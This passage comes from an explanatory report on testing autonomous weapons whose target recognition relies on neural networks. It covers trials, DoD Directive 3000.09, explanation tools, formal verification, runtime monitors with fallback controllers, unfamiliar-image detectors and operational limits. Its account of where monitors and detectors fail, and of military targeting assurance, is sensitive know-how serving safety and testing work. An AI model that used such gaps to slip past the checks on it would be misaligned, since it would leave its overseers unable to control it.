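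However, the inserted buses never pass through the camera's lens, so they may have sharper edges than real ones. If the network reacts to those edges, the test results will be misleading. Testers can check for this by flying past a real bus parked on the range, then flying the same route with an inserted copy in its place.

### Live trials

In live trials, the munition flies against real vehicles, at first without explosives. The Department of Defense's methods also include testing on surrogate platforms, which here could mean mounting the munition's camera and computer on a cheaper drone. The vehicles, airspace and crews are still expensive.

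If the munition makes 20 independent passes over civilian trucks and attacks none, its true rate of wrongful attacks could still be 14 percent, so the trials cannot replace tests on thousands of images. They are much better at exposing a bad simulation. If the simulator predicted that the network would recognise 95 percent of tanks and it recognises only 14 out of 20, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because a network that was right 95 percent of the time would do so badly in only about one series in 3,000. Testers should write down their predictions before each flight, because afterwards it is tempting to blame a poor result on an unusual day.

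Such a result casts doubt on all the simulated results. To find the cause, engineers need a recording of every image the camera took and the network's output for each. They can then run the network again on the same images, and on edited versions, to see whether haze, motion or the background caused the failure. Without the recording, they could not repeat the failure or explain it.

### Trials with soldiers

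In earlier tests, engineers who know the munition choose where it flies, but in an operational test, ordinary soldiers plan and carry out missions with it against people playing the enemy. Testers measure the result of the whole mission, including the soldiers' decisions. For example, three crews out of 12 might draw a search area that includes a village road because their map is old. The network's error rate would be the same, but the munition would be operating among far more civilian vehicles than the earlier tests assumed.

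Before a launch, testers can also ask the crews where they expect the munition to fail. If the crews expect it to work better in haze than at night, when the opposite is true, they have misunderstood the munition.

Operational tests are short, involve few crews and take place on ranges where no enemy is firing. An error that the neural network makes once in 1,000 encounters will probably not occur during the test. The soldiers also know that evaluators are watching, so they may check the network's output more carefully than they would after a week of little sleep.

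### Joining the evidence

By now the testers have a large pile of results, none of which is sufficient alone. An assurance case arranges them into an argument, with a main claim at the top, smaller claims that together support it, and evidence for each. The Department of Defense recommends such cases for autonomous systems. The main claim for the munition might be that it is acceptably safe for civilians on open farmland in one named region between May and September. It could rest on these four claims:

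| Claim | Evidence | Chief doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The network mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for armoured ones | 3,000 independent images without an error | Mislabelled images |
| The munition does not attack outside its search area or after its time limit | Readable code and 200 flights | Jammed navigation |
| Crews choose suitable search areas | Operational test with 12 crews | Old maps and tired crews |
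| The test conditions represent the region | Weather records and a survey of terrain and vehicles | Nobody knows which differences matter to the network |

The weakest claim is that the network will perform the same in the region where the weapon will be used as it did on the test range, and the network's claimed error rate depends on that claim. A survey can show that the two places have similar temperatures, fields and trucks, but the network may respond to a difference that the surveyors did not record.

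Testers can strengthen this claim by collecting images from the region itself, labelling as many as they can and using metamorphic tests on the rest. They can also narrow the main claim to a smaller area or a shorter season. They should not treat the whole case as strong just because most of its parts are. If each of the four claims independently had a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 81 percent.

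A developer who wants approval can easily abuse an assurance case by selecting favourable evidence. A reviewer should therefore ask what would make each claim false and whether anyone has looked for that evidence. For an opaque component, the reviewer can then see exactly where the argument depends on an untested assumption about the network.

### The American rules

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets the US Department of Defense's rules for testing and approving such weapons. It was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to be public. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton,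 2026), published on 23 September, still described the existing procedure as current, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

The directive requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the Department of Defense buys them. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses realistic countermeasures. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator. The department gives no figure for sufficient confidence. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set. It also explains that minimising failures means reducing them to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission.

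For weapons with AI, testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. This helps when the enemy changes its camouflage, but each retraining can introduce new errors. The directive therefore requires appropriate tests of any change made after the first operational test, to check that critical safety features have not got worse.

The directive addresses opacity only briefly. Under it, the people responsible for a weapon should be able to inspect, audit and explain its technology and data, to a degree appropriate to the possible consequences of a failure. The directive does not define "explainable", so it does not clearly rule out the munition's network or give testers a standard for what would be enough.

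Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the officials check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check the test results, the final legal review, the controls and the arrangements for training and monitoring. If a substantial change to the algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures takes the weapon outside what the officials approved, it needs both approvals again. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

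The munition would need this review because its operator chooses only "armoured vehicles", and the Department of Defense does not accept a general class as a specific group of targets. A Lupynis-type drone would not, since the pilot selects the vehicle. The directive also exempts some supervised defensive weapons, such as those that intercept incoming missiles. Whether a weapon needs the review depends more on how it is used than on its technology. Even with the same network, the munition could count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review if it had no search mode and crews fired it only at a particular column of tanks they had already found, with nothing else likely to be in view. It would still need testing and legal review.

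The directive treats training as a separate requirement. The military services must certify that operators can use the weapon with appropriate judgement and within the law. They must also review their training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and cannot do under realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. The department's September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems describes 29 methods and matches them to problems such as black-box components, but none of the methods is operator training. The closest entries concern testing the user interface and measuring how well people and machines perform together. The omission is understandable in a manual for testers, but it leaves them without a method for teaching crews about the network's weaknesses.

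### Keeping up with new versions

Wood and Hamilton warn that testing a network can take longer than developing its next version. If the review begins only when the weapon is ready, officials are always examining old software, and any defect they find requires costly changes to every version built on it. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to give advice when the company wants it.

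Such an adviser could have told the munition's makers that pickup trucks make a poor target category before anyone collected 50,000 pictures of them. But the adviser could not speed up 6,000 independent trials. The company also decides when to ask for advice, so the final review would still need independent testers. Wood and Hamilton themselves say that cutting bureaucracy cannot remove the basic difficulty of testing machine learning quickly.

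The White House also ordered the defence department and intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, by early October 2026. It asked for plans for an AI test range as well. Standard methods could save time by letting testers reuse images, simulators and software for each new version. The order allows classified methods, so outsiders may not be able to judge all of them.

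### Rules elsewhere

In 2023, the US State Department issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which applies similar principles internationally. The Department of Defense counted 58 endorsing states in September 2025, including Britain, France, Japan and Australia, but not Russia, China, India or Pakistan. The endorsing states agree that military AI should have well-defined uses, that they should test it rigorously for those uses throughout its life, and that the people who use or approve it should understand its limits. They also agree that they should make sure safety features do not deteriorate in systems that keep learning. The declaration is not legally binding, and each state decides what counts as rigorous testing.

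Britain's defence ministry published more detailed rules in November 2024, in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. They cover AI throughout the armed forces and the ministry, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons, with or without AI. In the United States, a drone whose network only follows a vehicle that the pilot has picked is exempt from senior review because the pilot made the choice. The British rules would still apply to that drone because it uses a neural network.

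## Can explanation tools or mathematical proof open the box?

Explanation tools estimate which parts of an image influenced a network's answer. Formal verification proves how a network behaves for every input within precisely defined limits. Both can uncover faults that ordinary tests miss, but nobody appears to have used either to show how a target-recognition network will classify every bus that might appear in its images.

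### Three ways to explain one answer

A saliency map shows how sensitive a network's answer is to each pixel. The network turns an image into a score for each class, such as "tank". A program then calculates how fast the tank score s changes as pixel xᵢ gets brighter, the derivative ∂s/∂xᵢ, and highlights the pixels with the largest derivatives. Training uses much the same calculation but varies the network's parameters instead of the image.

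The map shows how the score responds to tiny changes in the image, but a tester may care about large ones. For example, a score might rise with the brightness of a tank's engine until the brightness reaches 1, then stay level. If the engine in this image has a brightness of 2, a slight change doesn't affect the score, so the map leaves the engine blank, even though removing the engine would lower the score.

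LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, makes larger changes. A program might divide a thermal image into 50 patches, hide different patches at random in 1,000 copies, and run the network on each copy. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

score ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + b₅₀z₅₀

where zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The patches with the largest values of b mattered most for this image. The Department of Defense points out that LIME needs only inputs and outputs, so a tester can use it even if the vendor keeps the parameters secret. It works best when the network gives a numerical score and not just a label.

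The formula can still misdescribe the network. Suppose a network gives a score of 1 if it detects a tank's tracks, its turret or both, and 0 if it detects neither. Fitting the formula to all four combinations with equal weight gives 0.5 for the tracks, 0.5 for the turret and a constant of 0.25. If a bush hides the tracks but not the turret, the formula predicts a score of 0.75, but the network gives 1.

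Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are parts of the image. A program adds the parts in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the score. Say that an image with everything hidden scores 0, the vehicle alone scores 6, the ground alone scores 4, and both together score 8. The vehicle adds 6 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, an average of 5. The ground adds 4 or 2, an average of 3, so it receives 3/8 of the credit. For n parts, the value of part i is

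φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in the group, and v(S) is the score when only that group is visible. Fifty patches would give more than a quadrillion groups, so in practice programs take samples or use a few large regions. Li and colleagues used three for their radar images: the vehicle, its radar shadow and the ground.

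Hiding part of an image also requires choosing what to fill it with. A radar shadow is already almost black, so filling it with black would barely change the image and would make the shadow seem unimportant. Li and colleagues filled hidden regions with random noise instead.

The Department of Defense describes another version of Shapley values, in which developers retrain the network without each part of the input. This version measures whether a part contains information that some network could use. The radar study kept each network fixed and measured what that network used. A legal reviewer who receives Shapley values from a manufacturer should therefore ask which version they are.

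All three methods describe the network's answer whether or not it is correct. If a network mistakes a bus for a tank, the map may still highlight the bus.

### Is the explanation true?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the network did. One way to check a saliency map is to replace the network's parameters with random ones. The altered network can no longer recognise tanks, so its map should look very different. If the map still outlines the tank, the method is probably just tracing edges in the picture.

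Testers can also hide the region that an explanation marks as important and compare the drop in score with the drop from hiding a random region of the same size. But hiding part of an image may itself confuse the network, as may have happened in the radar test by Belloni and colleagues. LIME and Shapley values can have the same weakness because they also rely on images with parts missing.

Changing the suspected cause gives stronger evidence. In their 2023 study, Li and colleagues suspected that networks recognised vehicle types partly by how bright the vehicle was compared with the ground. They randomly rescaled the ground's brightness so that this ratio no longer revealed the type, and the ground's relative contribution to the networks' decisions fell. It remained substantial in networks with many parameters, which they attribute to the ground's texture, since rescaling doesn't change it.

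Their results also show how an average can hide a fault. In one small network, the vehicle received 45 percent of the credit overall, more than the ground or the shadow. But for four of the ten vehicle types, its contribution was negative, meaning the network became more confident of the right answer when the vehicle was replaced with noise.

This is good evidence that explanation methods can help specialists find shortcuts. But the specialists already suspected that the network relied on the ground, and they had outlines of the vehicle and shadow in every image. Dividing an image into those regions would not reveal that a network relied on a pattern of sensor noise spread across all of them. The study also did not test whether engineers or operators would make better decisions after seeing the Shapley values.

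### What DARPA wanted from explanations

*The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, lists four uses for explanations: diagnosing a fault, predicting what a system will do, finding the limits within which it is dependable, and helping people trust it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had recently started its Explainable AI programme, which covered all four. Each use may need a different kind of explanation. An engineer looking for a fault might want to know which layer of the network went wrong, while a commander needs to know whether the weapon works in fog.

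DARPA's measures of success included how satisfied people were with an explanation, and how well it helped them diagnose unexpected behaviour and predict what the system would do next. An explanation can score well on one measure and badly on another. Operators reviewing 100 images with highlighted maps might be very satisfied with the maps' clarity but accept all 100 of the network's answers, including ten wrong ones. The maps might even strengthen automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice. A useful experiment would therefore include a group without maps, and count both the wrong answers that people caught and the right answers that they rejected.

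The programme does not seem to have given military testers a standard tool. In 2025 the Department of Defense still recommended general-purpose methods, including LIME, a 2016 method that predates the programme. Legal scholars who want weapons to explain their decisions are asking for more than these methods provide.

### Recording a weapon's internal states

Cognitive instrumentation means measuring the internal states of a system's decision-making software, much as engineers measure temperature and pressure inside an engine. According to the Department of Defense, the recorded data can include sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings, and the steps that led to a decision.

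Recordings of the system's internal outputs are most useful for locating a fault. If a hypothetical loitering munition dives at a bus during a trial, the recording might show that the network correctly labelled the bus as civilian but the tracking software confused it with a nearby tank. Engineers would then know to correct the tracker. If the recording shows that the network labelled the bus "armoured" with a score of 0.93, they would know that the network failed, but not why.

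Recording more of the network does not automatically solve this. Haugh and colleagues warn that, generally, a complete record is too complex to understand and a small part of it is not enough for an explanation. They see "many tricky steps" between listing the weights in layer 17 and concluding that a network recognises cats by their ears and colouring. A system that reports its own reasons would have the same problem, because testers would have to look inside it to check whether the reports were true.

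The volume of data is also a problem. If a network produces a million internal values per image, at four bytes each and 30 images a second, a 20-minute flight generates 144 gigabytes. Storing or transmitting that much data takes power, weight and cooling, which are limited on a small drone. Developers often remove diagnostic equipment before fielding for reasons like these, but the Department of Defense suggests keeping it in AI systems because retraining can change their performance unpredictably.

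In 2025 the Department of Defense called cognitive instrumentation an emerging solution, but said that resources for it were lacking and that it might not make AI components understandable.

Researchers in a field often called mechanistic interpretability try to supply the missing steps by studying a network's internal mechanisms. They look for patterns of internal values that correspond to something recognisable, such as a wheel, then alter those values to see whether the output changes as expected. They can identify some patterns this way, but they cannot yet fully explain a large network. In the US Navy and Air Force experiment with 50 copies of a radar network, researchers examined internal representations only to measure how familiar each image was, and that measure predicted errors poorly. There seems to be no public example of engineers explaining a fielded weapon's recognition or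 control network from its internal mechanisms.

### Would a readable model work as well?

Developers could avoid the need for explanations by using a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a table. The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate, but that depends largely on the task.

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers first used a lookup table, in which an engineer could check the advice for any listed situation. The table's drawback was mainly practical, because it took up more than two gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft computers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes how developers experimentally replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that needed less than three megabytes. Early results showed no loss of safety,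 and the networks sometimes did better than the table because they give smoothly changing values between its entries.

For images, the loss of accuracy seems more serious. No table could have an entry for every possible thermal image, and hand-designed features adapted poorly to new conditions. But high scores on the MSTAR radar benchmark are weak evidence that deep networks are better, because they can score well by using the ground around the vehicles. A fair comparison would test both kinds of model on vehicles in new places.

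Engineers can also combine neural networks with written rules. One network could detect tracks, another a turret and a third a gun barrel, and a written rule could require at least two of these parts before the weapon treats a vehicle as a tank. Reviewers could read and debate that rule. Each detector would still be a black box, but testers could check it separately, and an operator could see which parts the detectors had reported.

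### Proving what a network will do

The ACAS Xu networks have also become the standard example for formal verification. Each has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs one of five instructions, either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Testers had run an earlier version through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the tested points.

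A verification tool can cover all the points at once. Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Take two inputs, a and b, each anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, a − b) and h₂ = max(0, b − a)

The network outputs a turn command whenever 0.3 − h₁ − h₂ is positive. Each neuron can reach at most 0.2, so setting both to 0.2 gives a lower bound of 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1, which doesn't prove that the network always outputs a turn command. But the two neurons can never both be above zero. If a is at least as large as b, then h₂ is zero and the output is at least 0.1. If b is larger, then h₁ is zero and the output is again at least 0.1. The network therefore outputs a turn command for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

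A network with 300 neurons could have as many as 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases to check. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly for every network. In practice, their program often had to split only about a tenth of the neurons into cases to settle the rest.

The researchers used the program to check ten requirements. One was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead under specified conditions. Another concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The program proved this second requirement for 41 of the 45 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four.

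A failed proof can also be informative. The program found a case where one network departed from the original table. This confirmed a discrepancy seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another requirement failed for 35 networks, but the developers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the written requirement.

The program could also prove local robustness. A network is robust at input x, up to a limit δ, if

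for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for all i, the network gives x′ the same answer as x

In other words, the answer stays the same as long as no input changes by more than δ. For one of five tested situations, Katz and colleagues proved this at δ = 0.025 but found a counterexample at δ = 0.05. For another, a proof took six seconds at δ = 0.01 and four hours at δ = 0.1.

### How far verification has come

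Verification tools are now much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question, with many answers taking only a few seconds. They proved 139 requirements and found counterexamples to the other 47. The field is also growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 25 sets of problems, and the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets.

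The size of a network is no longer the main obstacle. The Department of Defense gives the example of a network with 10,000 neurons, verified in 2018. In 2026 the winning tool proved all 18 requirements for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its results on other tasks varied widely:

| Task in the 2026 competition | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu gives suitable advice in defined situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
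| An object's label stays the same after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| A detector still finds an object after limited pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| A traffic sign's label stays the same after limited pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Two of the three traffic-sign networks had recognised more than 95 percent of German signs in ordinary tests, but the tool still found many cases in which a permitted change to the image altered the answer. This doesn't mean the failure is common on the road, but an enemy who can alter what a camera sees might look for these cases.

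Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small colour photographs into ten classes. One network classified 83.5 percent of the photographs correctly, and a tool could prove that 66.0 percent would be classified correctly even if every pixel value changed by up to two steps on a scale of 255. A version trained for changes of up to eight steps classified 57.2 percent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 percent. Networks trained only for accuracy exceed 95 percent on the same photographs.

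The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and even the winner was penalised once. One tool reported proving all 200 problems in one set, while the next best proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so it is hard to tell whether the first tool was better or wrong. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that others can check. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but a weapon's processor rounds numbers.

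A proof applies to only one set of parameters, so engineers need a new one after any retraining. If a proof takes minutes, though, rerunning it for each new version is much easier than repeating 3,000 independent trials.

### Pixels and tanks

The ACAS Xu requirements are meaningful because the network's inputs are distances, directions and speeds, which an engineer can use to describe a dangerous situation. "Another aircraft is directly ahead" therefore translates into exact limits on five numbers. Nobody can translate "this image shows a tank" into exact limits on pixel values, which is why the weapon needs a neural network.

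Verifiers usually start from a particular image and prove that small changes to it don't alter the network's answer. Such a robustness proof doesn't show that the answer is right. If a network labels a tractor "tank", the proof only guarantees that it will keep doing so when the pixels change slightly. A network that recognises tanks by the grass around them could also pass, because slight changes in brightness leave the grass recognisable.

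The changes these proofs cover are also far smaller than those on a battlefield. In the camera-movement problems, typical limits are 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. If each proof covered 0.01 millimetres in either direction, one metre of straight flight would take 50,000 proofs, for a single object in a single scene. Snow, mud or a turned turret would change many pixels by large amounts, so a proof for small pixel changes would not apply.

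Even a proof about object detection may not cover the most serious error. The detector in the competition had to keep finding the original object in at least one place. A weapon's detector could meet that requirement by still finding a tank, even if it also labelled the bus next to it as a second tank.

Researchers are trying to describe larger changes by placing an image-generating network in front of the one they want to verify. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerned a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The generator produced runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Tools could then work with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and several settled all 60 questions. But the proofs cover only images the generator can produce, so they do not apply to a wet runway at sunset if it never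 produces one. Testers again have to find out how well a simulation matches reality.

For now, proofs are most promising for the parts of a weapon whose inputs have clear meanings. Haugh and colleagues give the example of proving that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is still rotating. Engineers might also prove that a small steering network never commands a turn sharper than the airframe can withstand, whatever the target's position and speed. That proof would still hold if the recognition network had mistakenly chosen a bus as the target, because it covers only the steering.

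## What limits the harm when the network is wrong in use?

Engineers can limit the damage from a network's mistakes without knowing why it makes them. In runtime assurance, simpler software monitors the network during use and takes over before the weapon crosses a set limit. Armed forces can also have a weapon stop an attack when it encounters an unfamiliar image, restrict where and for how long it operates, and keep checking it after it enters service.

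### A trusted controller behind the network

Runtime assurance pairs a network that is not fully trusted with a less capable but more dependable fallback. A monitor measures how close the weapon is to a limit, and a switching rule determines when the fallback takes over. The Department of Defense calls this a common design choice when a network's worst errors would be intolerable.

Suppose a neural network steers the hypothetical loitering munition, which must stay above 100 metres while it searches for armoured vehicles. The monitor reads the altimeter, and the fallback is a few lines of readable code that pull the nose up. The code has to take over early enough to work. If the munition is descending at speed v, and the fallback needs t seconds to respond and then slows the descent at a rate a, the munition loses

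v·t + v²/(2a)

metres of height before it levels out. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a rate of 10 metres per second squared, that comes to 30 metres. The fallback must therefore take over at 130 metres, or at 135 if the altimeter can be wrong by 5 metres.

This calculation doesn't depend on the network, so engineers don't need to know why the network commanded a dive, and retraining it doesn't invalidate the result. The standards organisation ASTM, in F3269-21, presents runtime assurance as an alternative to proving in advance that a complex function is safe.

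Fighter aircraft already protect human pilots in this way. Software on the F-16 rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground. According to NASA, the system entered service in 2014–15 and had saved nine lives when the agency counted.

An abrupt switch can disrupt a manoeuvre, so Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gradual one. Their software keeps simulating a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, from the aircraft's present position. It calculates the smallest margin h by which the aircraft would stay within its limits during that turn. It then mixes the pilot's command p with the backup command b:

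command = (1 − λ)·p + λ·b, where λ = e^(−βh)

The value of λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. Engineers choose β, which sets how early the backup begins to take effect.

In September 2024 the researchers ran 14 tests of this software over five flights in a modified F-16, with a human pilot who deliberately flew at the limits. The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and did not cross a geographic boundary. It exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g, because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the software intervened fairly far from the altitude floor.

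The paper counts all 14 tests as successes, which is fair for altitude and position but generous for g-forces. Singletary heads a company that develops this kind of software. In the tests, the software supervised a person, but the same mathematics applies to commands from a network.

### Limits that software can measure

Altitude suits this method because an altimeter measures it independently of the network, and 100 metres means the same in every scene. "Do not attack civilians" can't be written as a similar limit because no sensor measures whether a person is a civilian. The monitor would have to infer it from images, so engineers would need a second recognition network, as opaque as the one it was checking. Disagreement between the two networks would be a good reason to break off the attack, but they could also agree and both be wrong, especially if developers had trained them on similar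 pictures. The image may also not show whether a person is a civilian, as in the example of the bus that sometimes carries soldiers.

Engineers can still write cruder rules about things they can measure. If the munition carried a laser scanner, readable code could block attacks on any vehicle shorter than 5 metres or longer than 8. This would protect small cars and full-length buses when the network is wrong, but not delivery vans.

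The Department of Defense warns that a safety boundary involving many quantities at once is hard to define and to check in real time, even when the limits are measurable. The added parts also need their own tests to confirm that the monitor detects problems reliably, that control passes in time in both directions, and that the fallback can do the job. Some problems, such as the F-16's bobbing, arise only when both controllers work together.

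### The X-62A

The clearest public example of these safeguards applied to learned combat software is the X-62A VISTA, the modified two-seat F-16 that Singletary and colleagues used. The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies it. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that the aircraft's safety system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. The pilot can also disconnect the software at any time.

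The software came from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, in which AI agents first fought human pilots in simulated F-16s and won all five contests. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), developers had not yet trained the agents to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. Flight tests followed in December 2022 and April 2023. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks.

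Kohler's official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. In the dogfights, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI. If 1,200 miles per hour was the aircraft's combined speed, they would have covered the distance in little more than a second, which is a strong argument for automatic safety trips.

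Engineers could change so much software so quickly because they left alone the part that protected the aircraft. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that they hadn't changed these safety trips, and that no test had carried more risk than an ordinary F-16 flight.

The record is good but short. Even if nobody had disconnected the AI on any of the 21 flights, the true disconnection rate could be as high as 13 percent per flight, and the software kept changing. Kohler's statement also covers only the pilots' switch, so automatic trips may have occurred. Most importantly, the 200 limits protect the aircraft and its crew, so a safety trip would not have stopped the software from pursuing the wrong aircraft in a safe turn.

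Since then, the Air Force has given the AI more to do. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times over eight flights. That month, the school also tested additional rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits their users set, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The aircraft is due to receive a new radar and more computing power. By October the Air Force had more than 30 proposals for flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, although it had planned to select only three research scenarios. Safety pilots still fly aboard, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

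A small munition has no safety pilot, but some of the other safeguards would fit on it. Thomas (2024) describes flight tests of a drone controlled by agents trained in simulation. One mechanism reduced any command that was too large, and another disabled the agent if the drone exceeded its speed or altitude limits. A remote pilot could also disable the agent. A munition could use the first two mechanisms even when jamming cuts its radio link.

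### Flagging unfamiliar images

A monitor can also check the network itself. The Department of Defense suggests checking whether an input lies outside the range of the training examples, whether the output is unlike any seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would change the output. If any of these checks finds a problem, the munition could break off the attack or prompt its operator for instructions.

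The US Navy and Air Force laboratories that trained 50 copies of a radar network also tested a detector of unfamiliar images. The network produces 256 internal numbers for each image just before it gives its answer, and Rainey and colleagues treated these numbers as coordinates. They took noisy versions of the simulated training images as reference images, measured the distance from each one to its nearest neighbour, and set a threshold that 99 percent of those distances fell below. The detector flagged any new image whose nearest neighbour was farther away than this.

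Developers often score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The result depends heavily on which unfamiliar images the developer chooses. The laboratories' detector flagged all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of random noise, so it would score almost perfectly against either set, although a munition will rarely encounter random noise over a battlefield.

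For a weapon, it matters more whether the flagged images are the ones the network gets wrong. The table shows results for 1,345 real radar images, taken from angles similar to those in training. It compares the least and most accurate of the four network copies the researchers examined closely, with counts calculated from their percentages.

| Real radar images | Least accurate copy | Most accurate copy |
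|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 417 | 172 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 194 (47%) | 96 (56%) |
| Right answers | 928 | 1,173 |
| Right answers flagged | 212 (23%) | 336 (29%) |

With the better copy, the detector missed 76 of the 172 errors. If a weapon ignored every flagged image, its error rate would fall from 13 to 8 percent, but it would ignore almost a third of all images, and the network had classified most of those it ignored correctly.

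On clean simulated images, the detector was even less useful. It flagged 48 to 92 percent of them, depending on the copy, although the networks classified more than 90 percent correctly. Presumably the clean images looked unfamiliar because the networks had trained on very noisy ones. Rainey and colleagues tested only one detection method in detail, on small networks, so a better detector may be possible.

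This sort of detector may miss a shortcut. If a network has learned to associate sandy ground with tanks, a bus on sand may produce internal numbers similar to those seen in training. Checks on quantities known from other sources, such as Shaya's proposed comparison of radar angles, avoid this weakness because they don't rely on the network's internal numbers.

### Limits on place, time, targets and attacks

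A commander can also give the network fewer chances to make a mistake by limiting how long and where it searches. Suppose the munition's search area contains 20 civilian vehicles at launch, another 30 enter every hour, and the network mistakes 1 percent of them for armoured vehicles. In half an hour it would examine 35 civilian vehicles. If its errors are independent and it finds no tank first, the chance that it attacks one of them is 30 percent. After two hours and 80 vehicles, the chance is 55 percent. Halving the search area would roughly halve the number of vehicles the network examines, and moving the area away from roads might remove nearly all of the civilian vehicles.

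A limit on the number of attacks matters for a reusable drone or for several munitions launched together, but not for a single munition, which destroys itself in its first attack. Ten munitions with the same network could all attack the same aid convoy. If the crew launches one and can see what it hit before launching the others, they can stop after one mistake.

Simple code that doesn't rely on the network can enforce limits on the time, place and number of attacks. A geographic boundary needs a margin, just as the altitude limit did. If the munition needs 150 metres to turn and jamming has left its position uncertain by 200 metres, it must start turning 350 metres before the boundary. That uncertainty grows the longer it flies without satellite navigation, so the permitted area should shrink during the flight.

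A limit on target type is weaker, because the munition relies on its network to apply it. Removing pickup trucks from the target list doesn't protect a pickup that the network misidentifies as an armoured vehicle. Choosing targets that few civilian objects resemble still helps, because the network then has fewer difficult distinctions to make.

These restrictions also make testing more manageable. Ten weather factors with three settings each gave 59,049 combinations, or about 16 years of flights at ten a day. If the armed force fixes four of those factors by approving the munition only for, say, warm, dry, clear days with little wind, 3⁶ = 729 combinations remain, and testers could fly them all in 73 days. They would still have to vary the terrain and vehicles, and the enemy could still produce smoke on a clear day.

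The approved conditions can widen as evidence accumulates. The Department of Defense calls this task-based certification and compares it to human training, in which people qualify for one task at a time. It would withhold approval for any task in which the system has not proved trustworthy enough. The munition might first be approved for open farmland in summer, and for winter only after trials in snow.

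### Checking weapons in service

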